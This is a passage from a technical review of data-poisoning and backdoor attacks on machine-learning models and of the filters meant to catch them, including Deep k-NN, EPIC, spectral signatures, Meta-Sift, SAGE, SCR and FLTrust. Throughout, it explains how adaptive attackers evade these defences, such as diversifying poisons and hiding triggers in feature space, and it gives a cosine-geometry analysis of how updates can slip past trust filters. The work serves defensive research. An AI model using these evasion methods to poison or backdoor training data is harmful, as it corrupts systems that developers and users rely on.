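The filter's reference is partly trusted, because the network that computed the features learned from clean data, and partly self-fitted, because the neighbours came from the set being filtered. Peri and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the filter. They note that the filter may work less well if poisons do not cluster as they do in these attacks, and they present it as a baseline that shows the need for adaptive attacks.

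Aghakhani and colleagues tested the bullseye attack against Deep k-NN with 50 targets and eight networks. The table shows attack success rates:

| Neighbours compared (k) | Five poisons | Ten poisons |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 49.3% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 26.5% |
| 22 | 0% | 0.3% |

The attack survived small values of k much better than its predecessor, the convex polytope attack, which succeeded only 3.3% of the time with ten poisons and k = 8. But both attacks' success rates fall to roughly zero once k is about twice the number of poisons, as Peri and colleagues predicted. Each class had 50 images, so every value of k in the table is below their recommended range of 50 to 100. With ten poisons and k = 22, the filter removed about 21 of 490 clean images, a moderate loss.

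The class-centre filter worked less well as the number of poisons grew. Against five poisons, dropping the 10% of each class farthest from its centre nearly eliminated the attack, but against ten the filter had to drop 20%. Against 25, dropping 40% of the dataset lowered the attack's success rate only from 75% to 70%. Those 25 poisons made up half of the ship class, so they had a large effect on the centre the filter measured them against. Aghakhani and colleagues add that removing clean images gives the remaining poisons more influence over training.

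In all these tests, the attacker did not know about the filter. Aghakhani and colleagues argue, but did not test, that an attacker who knew about it could surround each poison with more poisons until they formed a majority of its neighbours. This applies Koh and colleagues' clustering method in feature space. Two of their results suggest it would work when the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's class, since most poisons then passed the filter. Adding that many poisons is feasible when someone fine-tunes a model on a few dozen images per class, but much harder with thousands.

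The other case is a target that belongs to none of the training classes, such as a flower shown to a model trained only on vehicles and animals. The training set has no images of the target's class to surround the poison and outvote it. Setting k = 50 fully stopped the attack on ordinary targets, but the attack on flowers still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required a k above 150, and the filter then discarded more than 70 of the 500 images, including 45 clean ones.

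### Poison that stays among its own class

Geiping and colleagues tested whether an outlier filter could find gradient-matched poison. They altered 2,000 images, or 4% of CIFAR-10, all in one class of 5,000. When the filter dropped 10% of that class, it removed 248 poisons and 252 clean images on average. Removing 500 images at random would have caught about 200 poisons. When the filter dropped 20%, it removed 467 poisons, compared with 400 by chance.

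The filter therefore did slightly better than chance, but left 88% of the poison in place at the first setting and 77% at the second. The attacker had not optimized against the filter. Gradient matching has no term that keeps poison close to its class in feature space, and the poison stayed close because nothing in the attack moved it away. The test did favour the attacker in one respect, because 40% of the class was poison, enough to change what counted as typical, while most of the other experiments altered 1% of the data or less.

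Deep k-NN also performed poorly in tests at the lower rate. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, which introduced EPIC, tested several defences on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 with 1% gradient-matched poison. In a short training run, the attack succeeded 25% of the time without a defence and 21% with Deep k-NN. Comparing a poison's label with its neighbours' labels does little to expose it when those neighbours belong to the same class.

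### Dropping images with isolated gradients

EPIC instead uses gradients to look for poison. After a warm-up of ordinary training, it computes an approximate gradient for each image, using only the last layer to save time. Within each class, it then picks a set of representative images, called medoids, so that every image has a similar gradient to at least one of them. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data. EPIC assigns each image to its closest medoid and drops any medoid with no other image assigned to it. Training then continues, and EPIC repeats this process every few passes through the data.

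Yang and colleagues argue that this works because only a few poisons make the attack succeed. They tried different combinations of 500 gradient-matched poisons and found that the smallest successful subset contained only about 8% of them. Most base images cannot match the target's gradient within the permitted pixel changes, so they remain close to their own class and contribute little. The few that can match it start from different images and follow different paths during training. For a while, their gradients differ from those of their class and from one another's.

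This could explain the test by Han and colleagues, in which the attack nearly always failed although EPIC removed only about 60 of 500 poisons. If only 40 or so of the poisons mattered, removing 60 could be enough. A filter could then stop the attack while retaining most of the poisons, or fail to stop it after removing the harmless 92%. It is unknown whether EPIC removed the poisons that mattered in that test.

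In the researchers' own tests, EPIC did well against every attack:

| Attack | Training | Attack success without EPIC | With EPIC | Accuracy without EPIC | With EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Bullseye polytope | Last layer only | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 40% | 0% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |

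Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that also works by aligning gradients. The EPIC filter lowered accuracy slightly when the defender retrained only the last layer, but by 5 to 6 percentage points when the defender trained from scratch. With a gentler setting, EPIC kept accuracy at 92.5% against gradient matching, and the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time.

The paper's threat model gives the attacker knowledge of the defence, but its experiments use standard versions of the attacks that aren't adapted to evade it. Yang and colleagues address adaptive attacks by argument instead. They write that effective poisons would have to form clusters in gradient space to survive EPIC, and that crafting images whose gradients stay similar throughout training would take a prohibitive amount of computation and might weaken the attack. They leave open whether a careful choice of base images could produce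 such clusters with less computation.

The argument has a gap because EPIC keeps a medoid if even one other image is assigned to it, so an isolated pair can survive where an isolated single image cannot. An attacker might post each effective poison twice with slight differences, much as Koh and colleagues added noise to copies of their poison. The copies would probably have similar gradients, and making them would take little computation. A defender could respond by removing near-duplicates, and only an experiment could show whether the attack or the defense would work better. The paper's theorem does not settle the matter either, because it limits how much dropping images can affect the training loss and does not cover the attack success rate.

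### Looking for backdoors as a separate cluster

In the usual backdoor attack, the attacker stamps a trigger on images from many classes and labels them all as one class. That class then contains both ordinary members and images that belong there only because of the trigger. A network trained on this mixture tends to represent the two groups differently, and several filters rely on detecting that difference.

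Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, describe two filters on learned features, both from 2018. Activation clustering trains a network on the suspect data, collects the network's features for every image in a class, compresses them to 10 to 15 numbers per image, and divides the images into two clusters. It always finds two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender needs a further check, such as training a new network without one of the clusters and seeing how it classifies the images left out. If the new network assigns them to other classes, their labels were probably false.

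Spectral signatures also starts from a network trained on the suspect data, but it scores each image by how far it lies along the direction in feature space in which its class varies most. The filter then drops the images with the highest scores. A strong trigger tends to create such a direction because only some images carry its signal. Robust mean estimation uses a similar search for a high-variance direction, and SPECTRE, a filter from 2021, applies robust statistics to the same task.

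All three filters are self-fitted in two ways. The poison is part of the data they divide into clusters or directions, and it also helped train the network that computes the features. An attacker can therefore try to change the feature space itself. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that finding backdoored examples without assumptions is not a well-defined task, so every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

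### When the attacker controls training

Tan and Shokri gave their attacker control of the training process as well as the data. Their poisoned images have a small white square in one corner and carry the attacker's chosen label, so the attack is not clean-label.

The attacker trains a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the features of backdoored images from those of clean ones. The main network trains against it, minimizing

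classification loss − λ × discriminator loss.

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images and the answers the attacker wants on backdoored ones. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards features that the discriminator cannot tell apart. The attacker does not need to know which filter the defender will use, because any filter that relies on a difference in features will have a smaller difference to detect.

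On CIFAR-10 with one type of network, spectral signatures left 54 of 2,241 poisons when the attacker had trained the model in the ordinary way, and the backdoor worked 1.5% of the time after retraining on the filtered data. With the adversarial training, 1,050 poisons remained and the backdoor worked 97.3% of the time. The filter was set to remove about 46% of the class, so it caught only slightly more of these poisons than random removal would have. Against activation clustering, the adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 1.9% to 96.2%, even though the researchers assumed that the defender would always discard the cluster with more poison.

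The result applies only to a defender who computes features with the attacker's network. Both conditions used the same poisoned images and differed only in training. A defender who ignored the supplied model and trained a new one on the same data would be in the ordinary case, where spectral signatures removed 98% of the poison. The attack matters for people who download trained models and use them to inspect data, but it does not show that someone who only contributes data can evade the filters.

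### When the attacker only supplies data

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, showed that such an attacker can evade them too. Their attacker contributes a small part of the training data and cannot influence how the defender trains.

In this design, the attacker adds the trigger to images but gives only some of them the false label. The others keep their correct labels, which prevents the network from learning that the trigger alone determines the class. To fit both groups, the network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, so the features of poisoned and clean images become more alike. This also weakens the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint or partial versions of the trigger in the training images and saves the stronger version for activating the backdoor. The training versions vary from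 image to image, which also scatters the poison in feature space.

Qi and colleagues compared two versions of this attack with six older attacks on CIFAR-10. Each version used 150 falsely labelled images. One blends a faint picture into the whole image, and the other adds small patches. The table shows the share of poison each filter removed and the attack success rate after retraining on the remaining data. SCAn is another filter of the same family.

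| Filter | Poison removed, six older attacks | Poison removed, blended / patch | Attack success, blended / patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% / 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% / 10.0% | 62.0% / 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% / 0% | 76.0% / 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% / 0% | 78.2% / 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% / 0% | 69.0% / 94.8% |

Even against the six older attacks, only SPECTRE worked reliably. Activation clustering removed none of the poison from two of them, although neither was designed to evade it. An evaluation using only these six attacks would have made SPECTRE look nearly perfect, with attack success rates below 8% after filtering and almost no clean data lost.

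The blended attack needed both parts of the design. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the poison, and the success rate after retraining fell to 9.1%. Without the weaker, varied triggers, SPECTRE removed 28%, and the backdoor worked only 52% of the time even with no filter. Using less poison did not achieve the same result. When the researchers reduced an ordinary blended attack from 150 poisoned images to 50, SPECTRE still found 84% of them.

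The filters still constrained the attacker. Adding the correctly labelled images lowered the undefended success rate of the blended attack from 89% to 76.5%. With 1,000 falsely labelled images, both versions became much easier to detect, because the network saw so many examples of the trigger that it learned a strong signal for it despite the countermeasures. Even with fewer falsely labelled images, the poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily but not completely in feature space when the researchers fitted a linear boundary using their true identities. A defender with some verified examples of each could look for that boundary, which is related to SAGE's approach, but the four filters in the table have to find the poison without such examples.

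Qi and colleagues' attack is not clean-label either. Half of the triggered images in the blended version, and a third in the patch version, carry false labels that a person could notice. The comparison includes one clean-label backdoor among the six older attacks, and SPECTRE removed all of its poison. Its designers had not aimed it at SPECTRE, so the result doesn't show how a clean-label backdoor would fare if its attacker also tried to remove the separation in feature space.

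## How clean must the trusted reference be?

The filters that Qi and colleagues evaded take their reference from the poisoned data. An obvious remedy is to use a small set of examples known to be clean, and many defences assume the defender has one. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) assumes 250 guaranteed clean examples, on the grounds that trusted workers could produce or select them by hand. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) assumes 250 to 2,000 and suggests that defenders could photograph and label their own images.

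Some defences that rely on a trusted reference set fail if even 1% of that set is poisoned, and people cannot reliably pick out clean examples by eye. A fully clean set may still be inadequate if it represents too little of the variety in clean data.

### What a few poisoned examples do to a defence

Zeng and colleagues took five defences that need a clean set and mixed poisoned examples into it:

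| Defence and measure | Poison in the clean set | Result with a pure set | Result with the poison | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector: share of poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% | 50% |
| MNTD: chance of ranking a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one | 10 of 1,000 | 99.9% | 62.8% | 50% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repairing a backdoored model | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% | 97.4% |
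| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| MW-Net: accuracy when 20% of training labels are wrong | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 70.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, all five defences deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poison in the clean set, but the table supports this only for I-BAU. Two of the others had exactly 1% poison in their clean sets, Neural Cleanse had 3%, and MW-Net had 20% and still kept more than half of its benefit. Each defence was tested at only one level of contamination, so the results do not show where the decline begins.

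The frequency detector, which looks for unusual patterns in an image's frequencies, is the only one of the five that filters training examples. One poisoned image among its 100 reference images made it far worse than guessing. The damage was milder in another test in the same paper, where the researchers drew the 100 reference images at random from a dataset with 5% poison. About five of those images were probably poisoned, yet the detector still caught 45% of the poison from the same type of attack. The damage may depend on which poisoned image gets in, or on other details that differed between the two tests.

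The harm from one poisoned reference should also depend on how a filter uses its references. If a filter compares each example with the average of 100 references, one poisoned reference contributes only 1% of that average. But a filter that compares each example with its nearest reference can be fooled by one poisoned reference, which can make every similar poisoned example look normal. The early filter by Paudice and colleagues uses the fifth-nearest trusted example, so an attacker would need about five poisoned references close together.

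### Can people pick out a clean set?

Zeng and colleagues hired 48 annotators from three data-labelling companies. They prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small images, using a different attack to poison 10% of each set, and gave each set to three annotators. The annotators saw each image with its label and decided whether it was clean.

The filters caught about 92% of poisons with only a false label and 89% of those with both a false label and an altered image, but they missed more than 86% of the clean-label poisons. They also wrongly flagged 9% of clean images.

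At these rates, annotators hand-picking a reference set from 1,000 images, 100 of them clean-label poisons, would keep about 818 clean images and 86 poisons. Poison would make up 9.5% of the "clean" set, compared with 10% before selection. Even for attacks that alter both image and label, about 1.3% of the chosen images would be poisoned, which is more than I-BAU or the frequency detector could withstand. But the images were 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues leave open whether people would do better at higher resolution.

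A defender might instead draw the reference at random from the data and hope it contains no poison. If a share p of the data is poisoned, a random sample of n examples is entirely clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% poison, this is 82% for 20 examples, 37% for 100 and almost zero for 1,000. A clean reference is therefore much easier to get if the defence needs only a few examples.

### Finding a clean set automatically

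Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for a small clean subset of a poisoned dataset instead of trying to find all the poison. A model trained only on clean data should predict poisoned examples badly, because the attacker has changed their labels or their content. The method therefore looks for a way to split the dataset D into a part B and a remainder that solves this problem:

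maximize the total loss of θ_B on the examples outside B,

where θ_B = the parameters that minimize the loss on B,

with equal numbers from each class in B and at least half of D in B.

If all the poison lies outside B, the loss outside B should be high. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in B. A small network learns to set these weights from each example's loss, while a classifier trains on the weighted data. This takes only two passes through the dataset. Meta-Sift trains five such pairs of networks, applies random crops, rotations, flips and blurring to the images, and averages the resulting weights. It then takes the examples with the highest weights in each class.

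Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under each of 12 attacks. None of the sets contained any poison, even when the attacker had poisoned 40% of a class. They got the same result on traffic signs, faces and three subsets of ImageNet. The five simpler methods they compared it with often selected more poison than random selection would have. With Meta-Sift's images as the reference, the frequency detector caught 89% to 100% of poisons, about as many as with a truly clean set.

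Meta-Sift assumes that poison is a minority. When poison made up half of the affected data, the chosen sets had 24% to 63% as much poison as a random selection would. Choosing more images also raises the risk of including poison. On the traffic signs, the selection stayed highly pure against one clean-label backdoor only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the dataset. Even if the method can find the cleanest 5%, that doesn't mean it can find the poison. When Han and colleagues discarded the 1,000 images that Meta-Sift ranked lowest, they removed at most 105 of 500 poisons.

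Zeng and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks. In the more direct one, the attacker trained Meta-Sift's networks on the poisoned data, then altered the poisons to score highly. Those networks then selected only poisoned images for the attacked class. But when the defender trained new networks on the altered data, they again selected 1,000 clean images. The attacker had optimized against a fixed score, and training on the altered data produced a different one. A harder test would let the attacker retrain the networks after each round of changes.

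The disguise also broke the clean-label backdoor, cutting its success rate from 100% to less than 10%, so that result shows only that this disguise is bad. The evidence is better for a backdoor with false labels, because Meta-Sift kept it out of the reference even though the disguised attack still worked 92% of the time.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, found Meta-Sift less reliable for users who download a pretrained network and train only its last few layers. Its selections sometimes contained poison, even from simple backdoors. Their proposed method selects images that have the same neighbours at several layers of the network. It chose only clean images in 212 of 225 tests, but the attackers in those tests did not know about the defence.

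An imperfect selection can still be useful for some purposes. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) compared defences that used a truly clean 5% of the training data with defences that used data selected as clean from a poisoned set. The numbers of successful defences were similar, at 23 and 25.

### Comparing with known poison as well

Han and colleagues argue that a defender who inspects data carefully enough to confirm that some examples are clean will also find some that are poisoned, and should use both. The default reference for their method, SAGE, has 20 verified clean images, two from each class of CIFAR-10, and two verified poisons from the attacked class.

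SAGE estimates the probability that an image x is poisoned as

ĝ(x) = Σⱼ exp(τ cos(z, zⱼ)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ cos(z, zⱼ)),

where z is the feature vector of x, zⱼ is that of the j-th reference image, and gⱼ is 1 if that reference is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The filter drops x when ĝ(x) is at least 0.5. A larger τ concentrates the vote on the most similar references. Han and colleagues train the feature network on CIFAR-100, a separate set of images, by having it predict each image's class with the same kind of vote. It learns nothing from the 22 verified images, so it cannot overfit to them.

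The two poisons can outweigh 20 clean images only if x is considerably more similar to the poisons. Suppose x has cosine similarity a to both poisons and b to every clean image. SAGE drops x if 2 exp(τa) ≥ 20 exp(τb), that is, if a − b is at least ln(10)/τ. Han and colleagues report a learned τ of about 13 in one comparison, which would require a gap of 0.18, and 3.5 in another, which would require a gap of 0.66. In practice, x's similarity to the clean images varies, and those of the same class as x usually count most.

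The table compares SAGE with EPIC, the filter that drops images with isolated gradients. In these tests, 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 are poisons, as are 250 of the 100,000 in Tiny ImageNet.

| Attack | Attack success with no filter | SAGE: poisons found / images removed | Attack success with SAGE | EPIC: poisons found / images removed | Attack success with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
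| Feature collision, CIFAR-10 | 25% | 497 / 769 | 0% | 454 / 9,190 | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 496 / 832 | 0% | 481 / 9,237 | 15% |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 480 / 897 | 5% | 60 / 20,174 | 5% |
| Bullseye polytope, Tiny ImageNet | 30% | 126 / 187 | 10% | 87 / 40,036 | 30% |

The CIFAR-10 rows use the middle of three limits on how much the attacker could change each pixel. At all three limits, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons and kept attack success to 5% or less. It removed at most 2% of the data, while EPIC removed 18% to 40%.

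The number of poisons found is better evidence for SAGE than the attack success rate. Against gradient matching, Deep k-NN removed only 39 of the 500 poisons, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 5 percentage points under both Deep k-NN and SAGE, although Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the data. Something besides the removed data may have differed between the filtered and unfiltered training runs.

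On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only half of the poisons. The attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Han and colleagues warn that features learned on CIFAR-100 may not separate poison from clean data in other domains, such as medical images.

SAGE did less well against four clean-label backdoors. It cut attack success from 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On one of the four, three other filters cut attack success further than SAGE, but with lower accuracy. FLARE, another filter, did best on the other three but lowered accuracy to about 50%, which few users would accept.

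Verifying 22 images may also require inspecting many more than 22. At 1% poison, a perfect inspector checking random images would need to check about 200 on average to find two poisons. If an incident had already revealed which class was under attack, the inspector would need to check only about 20 images from that class, because a tenth of it is poisoned.

The expert can also make mistakes. If the expert were only as accurate as Zeng and colleagues' annotators, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of the two "clean" images from the attacked class was poisoned. Han and colleagues did not test the effect of such mistakes. Under their formula, if another poison were equally similar to one poison mislabeled as clean and to the two verified poisons, the verified poisons would get at most two-thirds of the vote, so SAGE might still catch it. If both "clean" images were poisoned,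 the verified poisons would get at most half the vote, and the new poison would probably pass.

Knowing what poison looks like is not always enough to remove it. Draganov and colleagues report that their text poison survives even when the defender knows exactly how it entered the dataset. It survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

### Why a pure reference may not be enough

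The clean references also have to cover the variety of the clean data. When Han and colleagues chose SAGE's clean references at random instead of taking equal numbers from each class, the filter removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, up from about 200. An ordinary image from a class with no reference can look more like a known poison than like any clean reference.

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses more clean references, 30 per class, and no verified poison. Its filter approximates each image's features by a weighted average of the clean references from its class, with weights fitted to that image, and subtracts this average. A large remainder may only mean that the image is unusual, so the filter looks for a direction in which many images of one class are displaced together and drops the images that lie far along it.

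Across 12 backdoor attacks, SCR detected an average of more than 99.5% of poisons on each of three datasets, while removing less than 2% of clean images. It detected 98.6% of the poison from the blended attack that Qi and colleagues had designed to hide in feature space. However, the test used 500 falsely labelled images, compared with 150 in Qi and colleagues' work, and larger numbers are easier to detect.

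Unlike Han and colleagues, they also tested random removal of the same number of images from each class. On CIFAR-10, backdoors still worked 94% of the time on average after random removal but less than 1% of the time after SCR.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the weighted average with the single nearest clean reference, the filter found only 18% of poisons on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets. Every reference was clean in both versions, so the difference in detection came from how the filter used them.

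SCR still depends on a clean reference. If a poisoned image got into the reference, the weighted average could reproduce part of the trigger's signal, and subtracting that average would remove the evidence of poisoning. SCR also assumes that the attacker targets one class, which it finds by comparing classes. Without that comparison, it removed 47% to 63% of clean images.

The same clean set can also be much less useful when the defender trains a model differently. Confusion Training adds clean images with deliberately wrong labels, which makes it hard for the model to learn ordinary features but still lets it learn the trigger. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it found 95% of poisons from a simple patch backdoor, using 300 clean images and a network trained from scratch. Zhang and colleagues gave it 1,000 clean images but trained only the last layers of a pretrained network, and it found none.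 The network trained from scratch could learn separate features for images with the trigger, but poisoned and clean images stayed mixed together when most of the network was fixed.

### How much does secrecy add?

Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against an adaptive attacker, but they expect hiding the feature network's weights and the choice of verified images to provide some protection.

Keeping the network's weights secret is unlikely to help much. The network takes half an hour to train on a public dataset with a published recipe, so an attacker could train several and look for poison that passes all of them. The bullseye attack already works this way against networks the attacker has not seen.

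Hiding the verified images should help the defender more, but less for the poisoned images than for the clean ones. The attacker made all the poisoned images, so it knows every image the defender could verify as poisoned. If it can make them all unlike one another, it does not need to predict which two the defender will find.

SAGE assumes that the verified poisons resemble the rest, which Han and colleagues call a more fundamental weakness. Secrecy does not prevent an attacker from making the poisons diverse. If the attacker used ten equally large groups of poisons with little similarity between them, two verified poisons would represent at most 20% of the total. Diversifying might make each poison less effective, but nobody has measured by how much.

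How much it helps to keep the clean references secret depends on what the filter computes. Any large random sample gives nearly the same class average, so hiding the sample provides almost no protection. With only two references per class, a different draw can change an image's score considerably, so secrecy may help. But poison that resembles typical clean images more than it resembles other poison should still pass with most draws.

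Keeping the reference secret also doesn't prevent contamination. An attacker who poisons 1% of a dataset may get poisoned examples into any reference drawn from it, even without knowing when or how the defender will draw it. A well-known curated collection may be cleaner than a random sample drawn after the attack, but an attacker can predict it more easily.

Private photographs could be both clean and secret, if the defender can collect enough to cover the variety of the training data. It is unclear how many that would take. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) shows that having some clean data makes a practical test for poison possible, but does not establish the minimum amount.

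## Does comparing gradients work better than comparing content?

Most of the filters described so far compare what examples contain, in pixels or in learned features. A gradient instead measures how training on an example changes the model. A photograph of a dog labelled "cat" looks like other photographs of dogs, so a filter that compares only content may keep it. Its gradient tends to point away from the gradients of correctly labelled dog photographs, because training on it makes the model worse at recognizing dogs.

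EPIC compares the gradients of training examples with one another. Other methods compare them with the average gradient on trusted reference data, so the score indicates whether training on an example helps or hurts the model on that data. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example and r the average gradient of the loss on the reference data. Training on the example moves the parameters by −αg, where α is a small step size. The loss on the reference data then falls by about α(g · r), or rises if the dot product is negative.

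### Weighting each example by how much it helps

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, turn this score into a training weight. At each step, their method takes a small batch of training examples and gives example i the weight

wᵢ = max(0, gᵢ · r) / Σⱼ max(0, gⱼ · r),

where the sum runs over the batch. Examples that would raise the loss on the reference get no weight, and the rest share the step in proportion to how much they help. The method recalculates the weights at every step because the gradients change as the model learns, which makes training take about three times as long.

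The same paper shows how this score relates to content. In a simple network, the dot product of two examples' gradients is a sum over layers, and each layer contributes

(h · h′)(e · e′).

Here h and h′ are the inputs that the two examples feed to the layer, and e and e′ are the error signals that training sends back to it. The first factor compares content, and the second compares the corrections to the layer's output. A mislabelled dog image resembles the reference dog images, but its error signal points in the opposite direction, so the product is negative. Comparing gradients therefore checks the label as well as comparing content. The label check is less useful against clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

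Ren and colleagues designed the method for mislabelled and unbalanced data, not for attackers. They prove that the loss on the reference data never rises during training if the steps are small enough. But a model could learn a backdoor while this loss fell at every step, because the reference data contains no examples of the trigger.

### FLTrust

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without sharing their data. A server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on local data and returns the change in the parameters, called an update, and the server averages the updates. Google uses this method for next-word prediction on phone keyboards. The server never receives the training examples, so it can't compare their content, but it can compare the updates, which serve as gradients.

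Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean "root" dataset, typically 100 examples. In every round the server trains on this set to produce its own update, r. It gives participant i the trust score

tᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, r)),

rescales each update to the length of r, and averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights:

g = Σᵢ tᵢ (‖r‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼ.

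The cut-off at zero excludes updates that point away from the server's, and the rescaling stops a participant from dominating the average by sending a very large update. Ren and colleagues' rule has no such rescaling, so an example with a large gradient can get a large weight.

The participants' data is still necessary. On one set of handwritten digits, a model trained only on the root set had an error of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust. Removing the cut-off also raised the error, to 28% without an attack and to about 90% under most attacks.

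Unlike the designers of many filters, Cao and colleagues tested an adaptive attack. Their attacker knows the updates from the server and every honest participant. In each round, it searches for the malicious updates that push the shared model furthest against the direction it would otherwise have taken. The table shows the test error when 20% of participants are malicious. In the last column, 60% of the root set comes from a single class.

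| Data | FLTrust, no attack | Plain averaging, adaptive attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack, unbalanced root set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spread evenly among participants | 4% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Digits, spread unevenly | 5% | 13% | 6% | 13% |
| Clothing | 11% | 90% | 14% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18% | 90% | 20% | 68% |
| Phone motion sensors | 4% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| Tissue images | 10% | 14% | 13% | 89% |

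With a representative root set, the attack added at most three percentage points to the error. FLTrust also withstood it with at least 40% malicious participants on most of the datasets. With the unbalanced root set, FLTrust failed on three of the six datasets, although every root example was clean. Without an attack, that set raised the error by only one to four points, so a developer who tested only clean training could easily miss the weakness.

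The evidence on backdoors was weaker. In that test, malicious participants added examples with a trigger and a false label to their data, then multiplied their updates by the number of participants. The backdoor worked up to 100% of the time without a defence and at most 3% with FLTrust. But FLTrust rescales every update, so the multiplication has no effect. An attacker who knew this would change the update's direction instead of its length.

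### How much room a high cosine leaves

Suppose that the reference gradient r and the direction a that would plant the attacker's behaviour both have length 1 and are at right angles. The attacker submits

g = c r + √(1 − c²) a,

which also has length 1. Its cosine with r is c, so the filter sees an example that helps on the reference. Its push towards the attacker's goal is g · a = √(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.8, that push is 0.6, or 60% of what the attacker could achieve with no filter at all. At 0.95 it is still 0.31.

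The result is very different if the attacker's goal is directly opposed to the reference, so that a = −r. Then g · a = −c, and every example that passes the filter moves the model away from the goal. Between these cases, the largest possible push towards the goal depends on the angle φ between r and a. If θ is the angle whose cosine is c, that push is cos(φ − θ). A filter that requires a cosine of at least 0.8, or an angle of at most 37 degrees, therefore blocks any push towards a goal more than 127 degrees from the reference, but it can pass examples that move the model towards any closer goal.

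FLTrust multiplies each update by its cosine c with the reference r instead of applying a high threshold. If the attacker has a negligible effect on the sum of the trust scores, its weighted push toward a goal a at right angles to r is c√(1 − c²). The maximum is 0.5, at c of about 0.71. Sending a itself would get a weight of zero, so the attacker does best with an update halfway between r and a. For a goal at any other angle φ to r, the maximum is (1 + cos φ)/2, which is zero only when the goal is exactly opposed to r.

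This explains why such filters should resist general sabotage better than targeted attacks. An attacker who wants the model to fail on ordinary inputs has to raise the loss on inputs like those in the reference, so a points at least partly against r. An attacker planting a backdoor doesn't have to raise the loss on a reference without the trigger, so a can be nearly perpendicular to r.

A defender cannot solve the problem by requiring a very high cosine, because honest gradients vary too. In a test described below, honest participants' updates had an average cosine of only about 0.4 with the server's update. An attacker who matched that figure could put 92% of an update's length into a malicious direction perpendicular to the server's update.

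The calculation covers a single small step, but r and a both change during training. It also assumes that the attacker can submit any g. A malicious participant in federated learning can do that, but someone who contributes training examples has to find an example with the right gradient. The gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues alters correctly labelled images to bring their gradients closer to a chosen one, and an attacker could use the same method to target a blend of r and a. But most images' gradients can be changed only so much this way, so a data poisoner would probably achieve less than the formula allows.

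### Sabotage and backdoors in recent tests

Two studies from October 2026 tested FLTrust against both kinds of attack. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, trained models to recognize intrusions in network traffic. Two of the ten participants reversed their updates to sabotage the model and also planted a backdoor by training on traffic with a trigger that marked it as harmless. Under a strong trigger, FLTrust stopped most of the sabotage, raising accuracy from 74% to 91%. In the same runs, the backdoor still worked 93% of the time, compared with 95% under plain averaging.

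The result depended on the trigger and the data. With a trigger one tenth as large, the backdoor worked 23% of the time under FLTrust and 40% under plain averaging. On a second dataset, FLTrust cut the strong trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to 59%. On a third, the backdoor worked 33% of the time without a defence and almost always with one. Tusar and Sazid attribute the 33% rate to a poor classifier that had barely learned anything, including the backdoor.

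Their own method, RepGuard, allows a rough comparison between gradients and something closer to content. It runs each participant's model on the clean root data and compares the model's internal features and outputs with those of a model the server trained. It also takes into account the participant's accuracy on the root data. RepGuard did no better than FLTrust against the strong trigger. With a trigger one fifth that size and data spread very unevenly among participants, the backdoor worked 48% of the time under RepGuard and 86% under FLTrust.

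That gap does not show that comparing features is better in itself, because RepGuard also mixes the server's own update into the average. When the researchers removed that step in another test, the backdoor's success rate rose from 49% to 71%. Results also varied widely across the six runs of each setting.

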